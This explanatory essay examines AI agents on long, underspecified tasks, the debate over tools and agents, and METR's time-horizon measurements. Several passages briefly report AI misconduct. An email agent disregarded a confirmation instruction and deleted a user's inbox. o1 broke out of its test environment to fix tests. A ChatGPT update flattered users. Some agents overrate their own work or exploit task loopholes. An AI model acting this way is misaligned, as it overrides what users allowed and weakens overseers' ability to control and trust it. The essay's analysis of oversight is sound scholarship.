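# How AI systems perform on long, underspecified tasks, and whether they are tools or agents

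## Underspecified tasks, long tasks, and the words tool and agent

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Most agents today run on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, and companies use them for programming, research and office work. Agents have become very good at some of this work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the latest measurements from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

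METR found the same models weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Judgement here means choosing well when no quick, clear test shows which choice is right. Doing an office assignment badly doesn't make an agent weak in general, because the same agent may well be able to complete a programming job that would take a specialist days.

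How far the weakness extends matters a good deal for forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that set out this definition in 2016, said AI would meet it if, for example, it could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that then made up most of the world's full-time jobs.

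### One request, three workers

Suppose a manager says, "Write a report on our customers." The request doesn't specify who will read the report, what decision depends on it, how far back to go, or whether someone who bought one item six years ago counts as a customer.

A new employee will notice most of these gaps and ask about them. A colleague of five years may not notice them, because they already know that the board is worried about renewals, that the sales database counts every branch of a chain as a separate customer, and that nobody finished last year's sixty-page report. An AI agent has only the sentence it was given and whatever files and databases someone has connected to it. It can write a fluent report within hours, but the report may not answer the question the company wanted answered.

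A task is underspecified when its instructions omit information the worker needs to do it the way the requester wants. This depends on the worker as much as on the wording. In the example, the sentence tells the colleague nearly everything necessary but tells the newcomer far too little. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a "two-hour task" in METR's tests is one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours, and that someone already familiar with the project might need less time. A model's time horizon is the human completion time of tasks at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually half the time. It therefore compares the model with the new employee.

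### Length, missing information, context and feedback

The customer report is hard for four reasons that people often treat as one. The task is long, the instructions leave things out, the work depends on knowledge of the company, and nobody can tell quickly whether the result is good. A task can have any one of these properties without the others.

A task is long if it has many steps that depend on earlier ones. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. By this standard, reading ten thousand customer reviews is a big task but not a long one. Finding out why two databases show different numbers of customers can be long, because each correction exposes another discrepancy that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Length also differs from running time, since an agent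 can watch an inbox for a month without ever doing a task longer than two minutes. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani (2026) distinguishes between reasoning over many dependent steps, keeping a process running for days, and having an agent that keeps its memory and identity from one task to the next.

Some tasks are long but not difficult in other ways. For example, converting a whole customer database to a new format might take a programmer two weeks, but with a complete specification and tests that run in a minute, an outsider could do it, and mistakes would show up almost at once. Agents are best suited to this kind of work.

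The instruction "sort this customer list" is underspecified because the list could be sorted by name, revenue, or date of first purchase. This is true even though the task takes seconds and the requester will see immediately whether the order is right. One clarifying question would resolve the ambiguity.

Context is what a worker knows about an organisation, project or client that the instructions do not state. "Name the customers in this photograph of last year's dinner" is a short, clear request, and anyone who was at the dinner can check the answer, but a stranger could not do it. Asking the manager who the customers are would not help, because a manager who answered would have done the task. The boundary between context and missing information is blurry, since instructions can omit background knowledge too. The practical difference is that one sentence can supply missing information,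 while context may have taken a colleague five years to learn.

Finally, tasks differ in how soon feedback arrives, and some never get a clear answer. "Estimate from this table how many customers will renew next year" gives any competent analyst everything needed to finish in an hour, but no one will know how good the estimate was for a year. If the task is to choose the better of two cover designs, there is no test to run.

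Feedback affects agents both in training and while they work. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the training process rewards success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America noted. During a task, an agent can correct its course if it can run a test after each change, but this is mostly not possible when it is drafting a customer report.

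In real jobs, the four properties tend to occur together. METR describes its software tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and measures of success that no program can score. If an agent does badly on a messy three-week project, the result alone therefore cannot show whether the cause was the project's length, the incomplete instructions, or the agent's ignorance of the client.

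### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own cannot query a database or save a file. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a scaffold (many engineers say "harness"), the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Tools here are functions such as a web search or a command line. The dispute over whether the whole system is a tool concerns a different sense of the word. Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defines agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

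For the customer report, the scaffold first sends the model the manager's sentence and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a request to use one of them, such as a database query for everyone who bought something in the past twelve months. The scaffold runs the query, adds the result to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model, which outputs a request for the next step, such as another query, a chart, or a draft page. This loop continues until the model outputs a statement that the work is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds. Any code usually runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage from mistakes.

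The manager never mentioned twelve months. That choice slipped in at the first query, and every later page of the report rests on it.

Some products that chain model calls together work differently. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process, and "workflow" for those in which a programmer has fixed the steps in advance (fetch the table, summarise it, format the summary). Agents, in Anthropic's description, can pause for human feedback at checkpoints or when they meet an obstacle. But an omission in the instructions may not look like an obstacle; the query for the wrong twelve months, for example, runs without an error.

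Small errors also add up. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman (2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*) that a system that gets 95% of individual steps right becomes chaotic over twenty steps. Such a system would complete all twenty without a mistake about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), if errors are independent and no failed step is repaired. Agents with good tests do repair failed steps, which is surely part of why they can now complete week-long programming tasks. Where no test exposes the error, the 36% estimate is closer to the truth.

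A better scaffold can make up for some of this. In one experiment, a developer at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model, a one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games. Working alone, the agent built something that looked right, but when the developer tried to play, the characters appeared on the screen and did not respond to input. The developer then gave the same sentence to a scaffold with three agents. A planner expanded it into a specification with 16 features, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator clicked through the running program and reported faults. This time the game worked, but the run cost more than twenty times as much.

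The evaluator was there because agents tend to rate their own work too highly, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults but classed them as minor and approved the work, so the developer spent several rounds bringing its verdicts into line with human ones.

This comparison comes from one developer, and it used a toy game, for which almost any sensible specification will do. The planner added plausible features that the request had never mentioned, such as sound effects and shareable links, without finding out what the requester wanted. If it expanded "write a report on our customers" in the same way, it could produce an excellent specification for a report the requester did not want.

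### What an agent carries from one session to the next

A model can take in only so much text at a time, and engineers call this limit its context window. They also call whatever is in the window "context". Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (words and pieces of words) that the model receives when it generates text. The colleague's five years of experience are context in the ordinary, much broader sense, and they reach the model only if someone puts them in the window.

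When a session ends, the context window is cleared. Ordinary use does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so the model is the same after a hundred customer reports as it was before the first. VentureBeat quoted Anthropic as saying that each new session begins "with no memory of what came before".

That is still true of the bare model but not of many agents, whose scaffolds now keep notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes the usual method. The agent first reads a directory of files from earlier sessions, then records its progress there as it works. It is instructed to assume that its context window might reset at any moment and that unrecorded progress may be lost. People can read these files too. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can export the files, restore earlier versions and share them among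 several agents. The retailer Rakuten credits such memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors in the same document, though this is a customer's figure in a seller's announcement. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a further feature, which the company calls "dreaming", that reviews past sessions on a schedule, looks for recurring mistakes and reorganises the notes, with or without human approval of the changes.

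The hard part is deciding what to write down. During a long task, the scaffold may replace older text with a summary, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says it is hard to know in advance which details later steps will need. Anthropic therefore keeps a full log outside the context window, where the agent can look things up. AAIF's *Agent memory* surveys current systems and finds that they do not yet provide a single solved design. Someone still has to decide what to record, how much authority a note should have, and how to replace it when it goes out of date.

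So the agent can improve at the customer report. A note can stop it from counting the branches of a chain as separate customers again, but only after the manager has complained about the mistake. The colleague learned much of what they know from meetings, lunches and awkward phone calls that nobody recorded.

### Three meanings of "tool"

A tool, in the plain sense, does what a person directs, step by step or task by task, while that person chooses the aims and actions. People who say that AI systems are "just tools" may mean any of three things.

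In one sense, a tool is a system designed to advise while a person acts. An assistant that lists the customers most likely to leave, but cannot contact them, is a tool in this sense, however clever it is. Holden Karnofsky's 2012 proposal to build tools instead of agents was about design. Designs are easy to change, and a company can turn this assistant into an agent in an afternoon by connecting it to an email account.

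People also call a system a tool because it cannot work unsupervised. Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, told Goldman in February 2026 that most business agents "absolutely require a babysitter". This is a claim about ability, which experiments can test. It holds for particular tasks at a particular date, and it may not be true of the next model.

The remaining meaning is that people control the system, which means they decide what it does and can stop it. A very capable system can still be under control in this sense. The colleague of five years writes the customer report without supervision, but the manager still decides whether there will be a report and what happens afterwards. Poor ability does not guarantee control either. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told an agent to ask for confirmation before it acted on her email. It worked properly for weeks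 in a test inbox, but in the real inbox it lost the instruction and deleted everything, and Yue, by her own account in Goldman, had to run to the computer to stop it. Her system was designed as an agent, was too unreliable to leave alone, and was not under her control until she reached the computer.

Arguments about AI shift from one of these meanings to another, often within a paragraph. A consultant told Goldman about a client who wanted to automate messages to investors. The AI wrote good drafts but could not tell when a funder was losing interest, so a person decided whether to send each one. The AI was a tool by design in this case, because its ability was limited. The story doesn't support the further conclusion that people will stay in charge of such decisions. A better model could make the check unnecessary, or a busy owner could drop it before then.

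The ability to finish a week's work alone also doesn't show that agents have stopped being tools. A programmer who hands over a week of well-specified work has still chosen the work and can throw away the result.

Claims about a system's design, its ability, and who controls it require different evidence. A product's permissions show how it was designed, and tests measure what it can do. Control depends on who sets the system's aims and whether it stops when told to. Failures at underspecified tasks are mainly evidence about ability, but they also raise a concern about control. An agent that guesses wrongly what its owner wanted needs a supervisor, and until someone notices the mistake, it is doing something its owner never chose.

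## The 2012 proposal to build tools instead of agents

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell declined in May 2012 to recommend the Singularity Institute, a small charity that worked on the dangers of very advanced AI. The institute expected someone to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It assumed that this machine would have a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, and would act to get the highest score. It also assumed that nobody would be able to stop the machine, so it wanted to find a safe utility function before anyone switched the machine on.

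Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's most capable people had checked the rule. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He suggested building a machine that would work out the best action and leave people to take it.

### Google Maps as the model

The proposal's example was Google Maps. The program compares possible routes, scores each one for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that would lead it to trick anyone into accepting it.

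Karnofsky described tools and agents as short sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate from the available data which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the other actions that scored well. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can turn an agent into a tool or a tool into an agent. IBM's quiz program Watson spoke its answers on television, but it could instead have displayed its leading candidate answers with their scores.

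He thought a tool would be safer because neither of its steps is an instruction to change anything in the world. It might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but it would have no motive to hide the problem. People could read its reasoning, and they could test a goal on the tool and look at the resulting plans before trusting an agent with that goal.

Karnofsky also thought tools were the more likely path, since almost all software already worked as a tool or easily could, and it kept getting better at new things. He suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring options before acting. If so, a system could always be made to stop after scoring the options, before it acted on any of them.

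Some people had told Karnofsky that a machine would reach AGI by rewriting its own code and would become an agent in the process. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. Others pointed out that scoring options takes data, and that collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky's tool would treat its data as fixed and, if more would help, recommend what to collect and why. As each step proved reliable, people could stop reviewing it. This procedure is sensible, but it could also turn a tool into an agent without anyone deciding that it should become one.

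Karnofsky had a weaker answer to the objection that teams racing for power would build agents to get ahead. He wrote that people that reckless would not wait for the institute's theory of safe goals either, so the remedy was security measures against them. That works as a criticism of the institute, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to build tools, because an ordinary company with a competitor has much the same incentive to build agents as a reckless one.

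### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had published a long reply by September. He argued that a planner that only gave advice would raise most of the same problems as an agent, and that the word "tool" made those problems hard to see. He did not claim that an AGI must be an agent.

Yudkowsky mainly criticized a short program that Karnofsky had sketched in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a conversation with one of the institute's supporters. The program turns the user's request into a scoring rule, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the highest score. Real planners cannot examine every action, and even Google Maps does not check every route. They take shortcuts to find a good plan rather than the best one, and the shortcuts partly determine which good plan they find. Yudkowsky counted four of its parts that nobody had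 explained how to build: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, finding plans, and explaining them to the user.

A tool's recommendations can be hard to explain. The full reason for a pawn move by the chess computer Deep Blue was a tree of billions of possible sequences. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, no doctor can confirm by reading it that the resulting protein will fold as predicted. Designers could reward the system for predictions that users understand and that come true, but this has loopholes. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the system reports that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction come true and gets rid of the disease at no cost. Rewarding the system for the patient's happiness instead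 would favour persuading the patient to take drugs.

Yudkowsky also disputed the idea that software naturally gives advice rather than acting. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix and a trading program buys shares without human approval. People mostly notice the software that displays things to them, so they overestimate how common such software is. He added that AI programmers were more interested in self-driving cars than in better maps.

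Yudkowsky concluded that either design would need full-time specialists in safe AI, because a planner and an agent would be much more alike internally than they appear from the outside. But he never established how much safety people gain by having to approve each plan, and he admitted he had made little progress on stating this precisely. A doctor who can't verify a DNA sequence by reading it can still test it on cells, but would lose that chance if an agent acted at once.

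### Bostrom on oracles and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared four types of system, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 15* lists as oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. An oracle only answers questions. A pocket calculator is a narrow oracle that is already superhuman. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next, while a sovereign pursues broad aims without waiting for commands. A tool is supposed to have no goals.

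Oracles are easy to isolate, and people can check some answers with little effort even though they could never have found them. But an oracle that aims to answer correctly might steer its users towards easy questions, or influence the world to make it more predictable. Even an oracle that worked perfectly would give its owner enormous power.

Bostrom doubted that a very capable tool would stay free of agent-like behaviour. Hard problems require a powerful search, which can find solutions that its designers never imagined, including dangerous ways of carrying out the search itself. The system might then behave like an agent without having an agent's safeguards. He suggested that an openly agent-like structure could be "a way of increasing predictability and transparency", since designers would know where to look for the goals.

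This advantage depends on a design that developers have not used. A language model has no separate list of goals that an engineer can read, whether it runs as a chatbot or an agent.

A tool might also recommend that it be used as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a person who asks a tool for the best plan within their resources. Those resources include the tool itself, a very capable AI, so the best plan may well involve using it as an agent. The tool wouldn't need to deceive the person, because this advice could be correct.

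### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern Branwen, an essayist, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that it would usually be right to let an AI system act without a person's approval. Part of the argument is economic. As AI systems get faster, approval takes up a larger share of the total time. If a system spends 50 minutes on a task and a person spends 10 minutes approving the result, dropping the approval makes the process 1.2 times as fast. If the next system needs only 5 minutes, dropping the approval makes the process three times as fast.

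Branwen's example is high-frequency trading, where no firm can be profitable with many people involved in its trading decisions. When a trading program malfunctioned at Knight Capital, losses mounted before people could find the fault and step in.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", human players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. Not all of them were grandmasters, but their choices still helped a great deal. From about 2007, by Branwen's account, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Humans now mainly prepare openings. People who approve suggestions all day also lose their own skill, as drivers do when they follow GPS directions.

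Most customers also want the result rather than the advice. Someone who uses Google Maps, for example, would prefer to reach their destination without having to drive. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator said that once a script at work answers a question reliably, it gets the power to act on the answer with as little human input as possible. The administrator still got surprises, even after long experience.

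Branwen also makes a bolder, technical argument that agents will be better than tools even at answering questions. Choosing where to look, how long to calculate and which examples to learn from are all actions, and a system that chooses well gets more out of the same effort. For example, a system might have to find a hidden boundary on a line where every point to the left is labelled "no" and every point to the right is labelled "yes". If it receives labelled points at random, it needs roughly a thousand of them to locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line. If it picks its own points, it can halve the remaining interval each time, so it needs about ten (2¹⁰ = 1,024). In general, for an error of ε, the number of examples falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

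The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that the human games did not contain.

Branwen also offers a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as any tool. The agent can always choose only to communicate, as a tool does, and it will do better than the tool whenever some other action helps. Branwen acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

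My difficulty with the word "action" here would be any reader's: it covers too much.

Choosing where to look in a photograph is very different from sending an email. A system could choose its own data, calculations and training examples and still only display an answer. The technical argument is mostly a reason to let systems learn by trial and error, and the case for removing the person who acts on the answer depends on the economic argument.

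### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) accepted that agents would be useful but denied that anyone needed a general one. He described "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems with bounded tasks that together could do whatever a general agent could. A superb translation system, for example, might need to know physics, history and psychology, but its task would end once it had translated the text. Some services would be agents for particular jobs, and others would develop new services. If a client wanted a machine designed, one system would discuss the client's wishes, another would turn them into a specification, and others would generate and test designs.

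Drexler argued that packing the whole process of AI development into one opaque, general agent would add risk without adding a useful product. Anyone able to build a self-improving agent must already have systems that are good at developing AI. They could use those systems directly to make any service they wanted, and test the parts separately. Human oversight doesn't have to slow the research down, because people can set its aims and monitor its results without taking part in every step.

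Drexler also answered the argument from speed. Trading and missile defence need decisions faster than people can make them, so machines will make them. Strategy allows more time, and an AI that could choose an excellent strategy could also suggest several for a person to choose from. He therefore expected senior decision makers to keep their authority. *AI as Normal Technology*, a later defence of the view that AI systems are tools, similarly expects people to stay in control.

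Drexler proposed a way to discourage manipulative advice. Let *q* be the probability that a client follows the advice, *V* the expected value of the outcome if they do, and *W* the expected value if they don't. An adviser that developers optimise for results will maximise *qV* + (1 − *q*)*W*, and whenever *V* is larger than *W*, it can raise this total by being more persuasive. Drexler would have developers optimise for *V* alone, which doesn't depend on *q*, so the adviser gains nothing by being more persuasive. The client still has to trust the estimate of *V*, which is the same problem as in Yudkowsky's DNA sequence example. Drexler also expected competition to work against his proposal, because developers who measure success by demand will favour appealing advice over good advice.

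Drexler also conceded that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, that people could use the services to build such agents, and that a group of services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Some customers will want the open-ended agents he thought unnecessary. For example, an owner might tell a system to make as much money as possible with minimal supervision. He called such money-maximisers a particularly difficult problem.

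*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, criticises it for neglecting foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report had given the critic the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each job, though the critic allowed that Drexler may not have intended this. Drexler had in fact described reusing well-tested components, such as those for vision and language understanding, in systems built for new purposes. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler applied the framework to large language models and still treated general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

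### What companies built and sold

The first widely used general AI systems were closer to Karnofsky's tools than to the agents his critics had in mind. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could discuss almost any subject, but it only produced text for a person to read. Its broad ability came mainly from learning to predict text that people had already written, which counts against Branwen's technical argument, at least in its strong form. Branwen's essay partly answers this by arguing that much of this text records people pursuing goals, so a model that learns to imitate it can also imitate an agent.

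Developers soon made use of that. They connected language models to command lines, search engines and email accounts, and companies now sell the resulting agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that building agents makes business sense because users want them. Branwen's economic prediction was right, and Karnofsky was wrong to expect that tools would remain the normal form of advanced AI. The success of reinforcement learning in coding and mathematics has also made the technical argument somewhat stronger again.

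Karnofsky's separation of calculating from acting still exists in these agents, because the model only outputs requests and the scaffold carries them out. A developer can make the scaffold wait for approval before it acts on a request. But a language model does not provide the clear display Karnofsky hoped for. It does not list every option with its score, and the explanation it writes may differ from the process that produced its answer. Yudkowsky was right to expect trouble with such a display, but less right about how developers would get a system to understand requests and predict consequences. Training on text achieved a useful amount of both without the formal mathematics he had asked for.

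Like Bostrom's genies, most of today's agents carry out a task and then wait for another. His warning about unforeseen solutions has some support. *If Anyone Builds It* cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. However, o1 could run commands at the time, so the case is weak evidence about systems that can only answer questions.

Drexler's predictions have a mixed record. Companies sell AI as a service and develop models separately from using them. The scaffold that built a working video game used a planner, a generator and an evaluator, which is also close to his picture of components checking one another. But one general model can fill all three roles, with different instructions for each, whereas Drexler emphasised specialised components. His fear that AI would give appealing advice instead of good advice came true in April 2025, when an update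 made ChatGPT flatter its users and OpenAI withdrew it.

The dispute was about how to design systems that would be very good at their work. Karnofsky, in his sketch of a program, assumed a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants. Drexler included requests for clarification among the tasks of advanced AI, but he told readers to assume effective use of language understanding. Yudkowsky worried about misunderstood wishes, though mainly in systems clever enough to find a disastrous way of granting them. None of them had in mind an agent that can program for a week and then misjudge what a manager means by "customer", and such an agent's mistakes do not settle which design is better. If someone types the wrong destination, both Google Maps and a self-driving car will choose the wrong route, but a driver looking at the map has a chance to notice before setting off.

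## METR's time horizons and its tests of judgement

The claim that an agent can program for a week rests on a method that METR introduced in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The method compares models released years apart, using the time humans take to complete a task as the scale. Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, were little help for this because a new one was usually too hard for old models and soon became too easy for new ones.

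### How METR measures a time horizon

Of the 170 tasks in the 2025 suite, 66 were single steps that took a programmer between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 took between a minute and thirty hours, and the remaining seven were eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. One 56-minute task was to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. A computer could score every task.

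METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up, the task's length is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4), and the fourth engineer's time is excluded. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

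Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as either a success or a failure. Where a task had a graded score, the researchers set a pass mark at roughly human performance. They then fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that best match the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The larger *β* is, the more sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of *t*, so going from one hour to two is the same size step as going from ten hours to twenty.

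Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, 65% at one-hour tasks, 35% at four-hour tasks and 10% at 16-hour tasks. (These numbers are invented.) The best-fitting curve has an *h* of two hours and a *β* very close to 1. When *β* is 1, the odds of success are *h*/*t*, so they are two to one for a one-hour task and four to one for a half-hour task. Four-to-one odds mean an 80% chance, so this agent's 80% horizon is about half an hour. In general, the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*).

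### If agents failed at a constant rate

The calculation for a system that gets 95% of its steps right, and so has a 36% chance of completing twenty without a mistake, also works for time. If an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time, its chance of success decays like a radioactive substance:

*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

In this model, the horizon *h* is a half-life. An agent with a half-life of two hours completes half of all two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord applied the model to METR's data in 2025.

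The model is easy to test because it fixes the ratio between the two horizons. The chance of success is 80% when *t* = *h* × log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 0.32*h*, so the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon for every agent. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times as long. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) cites METR's figures for GPT-5, which are 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon, a ratio of 5.5.

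The table compares the two curves for the invented agent, with *h* set at two hours in both.

| Human time | Invented results | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 89% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 67% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 33% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 11% | 0.4% |

A constant failure rate gives roughly the right shape for short tasks but predicts too little success on long ones, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the average success rate falls quickly at first, as the agent fails the hard tasks, and then more slowly, because it keeps completing the easy ones. This always makes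 the gap wider than 3.1 times if the mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

The choice of curve matters to someone who can make many attempts and use tests to identify the good results. For 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, the logistic curve predicts about two successes, while the constant failure rate predicts that there will probably be none. The choice matters less to someone who needs reliability, because both curves put the invented agent's 99% horizon at less than two minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons for real models because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

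### Messier tasks and missing context

Kwa and colleagues also asked whether their results would carry over to less tidy work. They checked the longer tasks for 16 "messiness" factors, such as limited resources, novelty, and an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But their performance improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

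If that pattern holds more widely, messiness delays success without preventing it. An agent that fails a messy two-hour task today might complete it after the time horizon doubles once or twice more. However, a computer could score even the messiest tasks in the suite, so the analysis provides little evidence about tasks where someone has to judge the quality of the result, such as whether a manager finds a report useful.

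The researchers also read 63 failed attempts by two older models. GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed in 12 of its 31 attempts, while o1 did this in only two of 32. o1's failures came from harder tasks, and in half of them it gave up too early. Agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to look for relevant information, as an agent writing the customer report would need to do.

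In another experiment, METR measured the value of context by comparing how long outside contractors and the code's maintainers took to make a small set of changes to METR's own software. The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long. The agents performed as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. An agent with a 90-minute horizon based on contractors' times might therefore have a horizon of only 5 to 18 minutes based on maintainers' times.

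### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months over this period.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR also repaired or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that agents could exploit. The long-run doubling time barely changed, but the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and for models released since 2024 it fell from 109 days to 89. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thought the likely reason was that the new tasks differed slightly in difficulty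 from the old ones. So part of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks.

Models soon began to outgrow the new suite too. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who had since joined METR, considered the prediction much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The table compares METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 with those from Time Horizon 1.1.

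| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR could still use these tasks to tell that a model was very capable, but not how capable. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to the newer Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

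The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Its doubling time of about 3.6 months means horizons grow roughly tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven-month rate. But that doubling time, about 110 days, lies between the two recent figures in Time Horizon 1.1, so the update is better evidence that the fast pace of recent years has continued, now on longer tasks, than that it has increased again.

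METR reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the newest models. In an evaluation published on November 9, it judged the model to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, meaning those whose results a computer can check. METR relied mainly on a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and on information from Anthropic. For its wider view of research at the company, METR points to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on much more internal information.

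### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

METR had already seen signs that a long time horizon does not guarantee good judgement. In its tests, Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions in the difficult ones. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. An agent with this weakness could count customers correctly but build its report around the wrong number.

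For the November update, METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems, a task close to METR's own daily work. A good evaluation has to measure something important, resist cheating, and stay difficult long enough to be worth building. A program can check whether an evaluation's code runs, but not whether anyone will learn much from the result. METR's researchers scored the designs by how useful its own staff would find them.

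The models did badly by that standard. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to the same summary. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless an evaluation could clear the bar without being useful. Either way, the models improved considerably in a year but had not yet designed an evaluation that METR clearly wanted to use.

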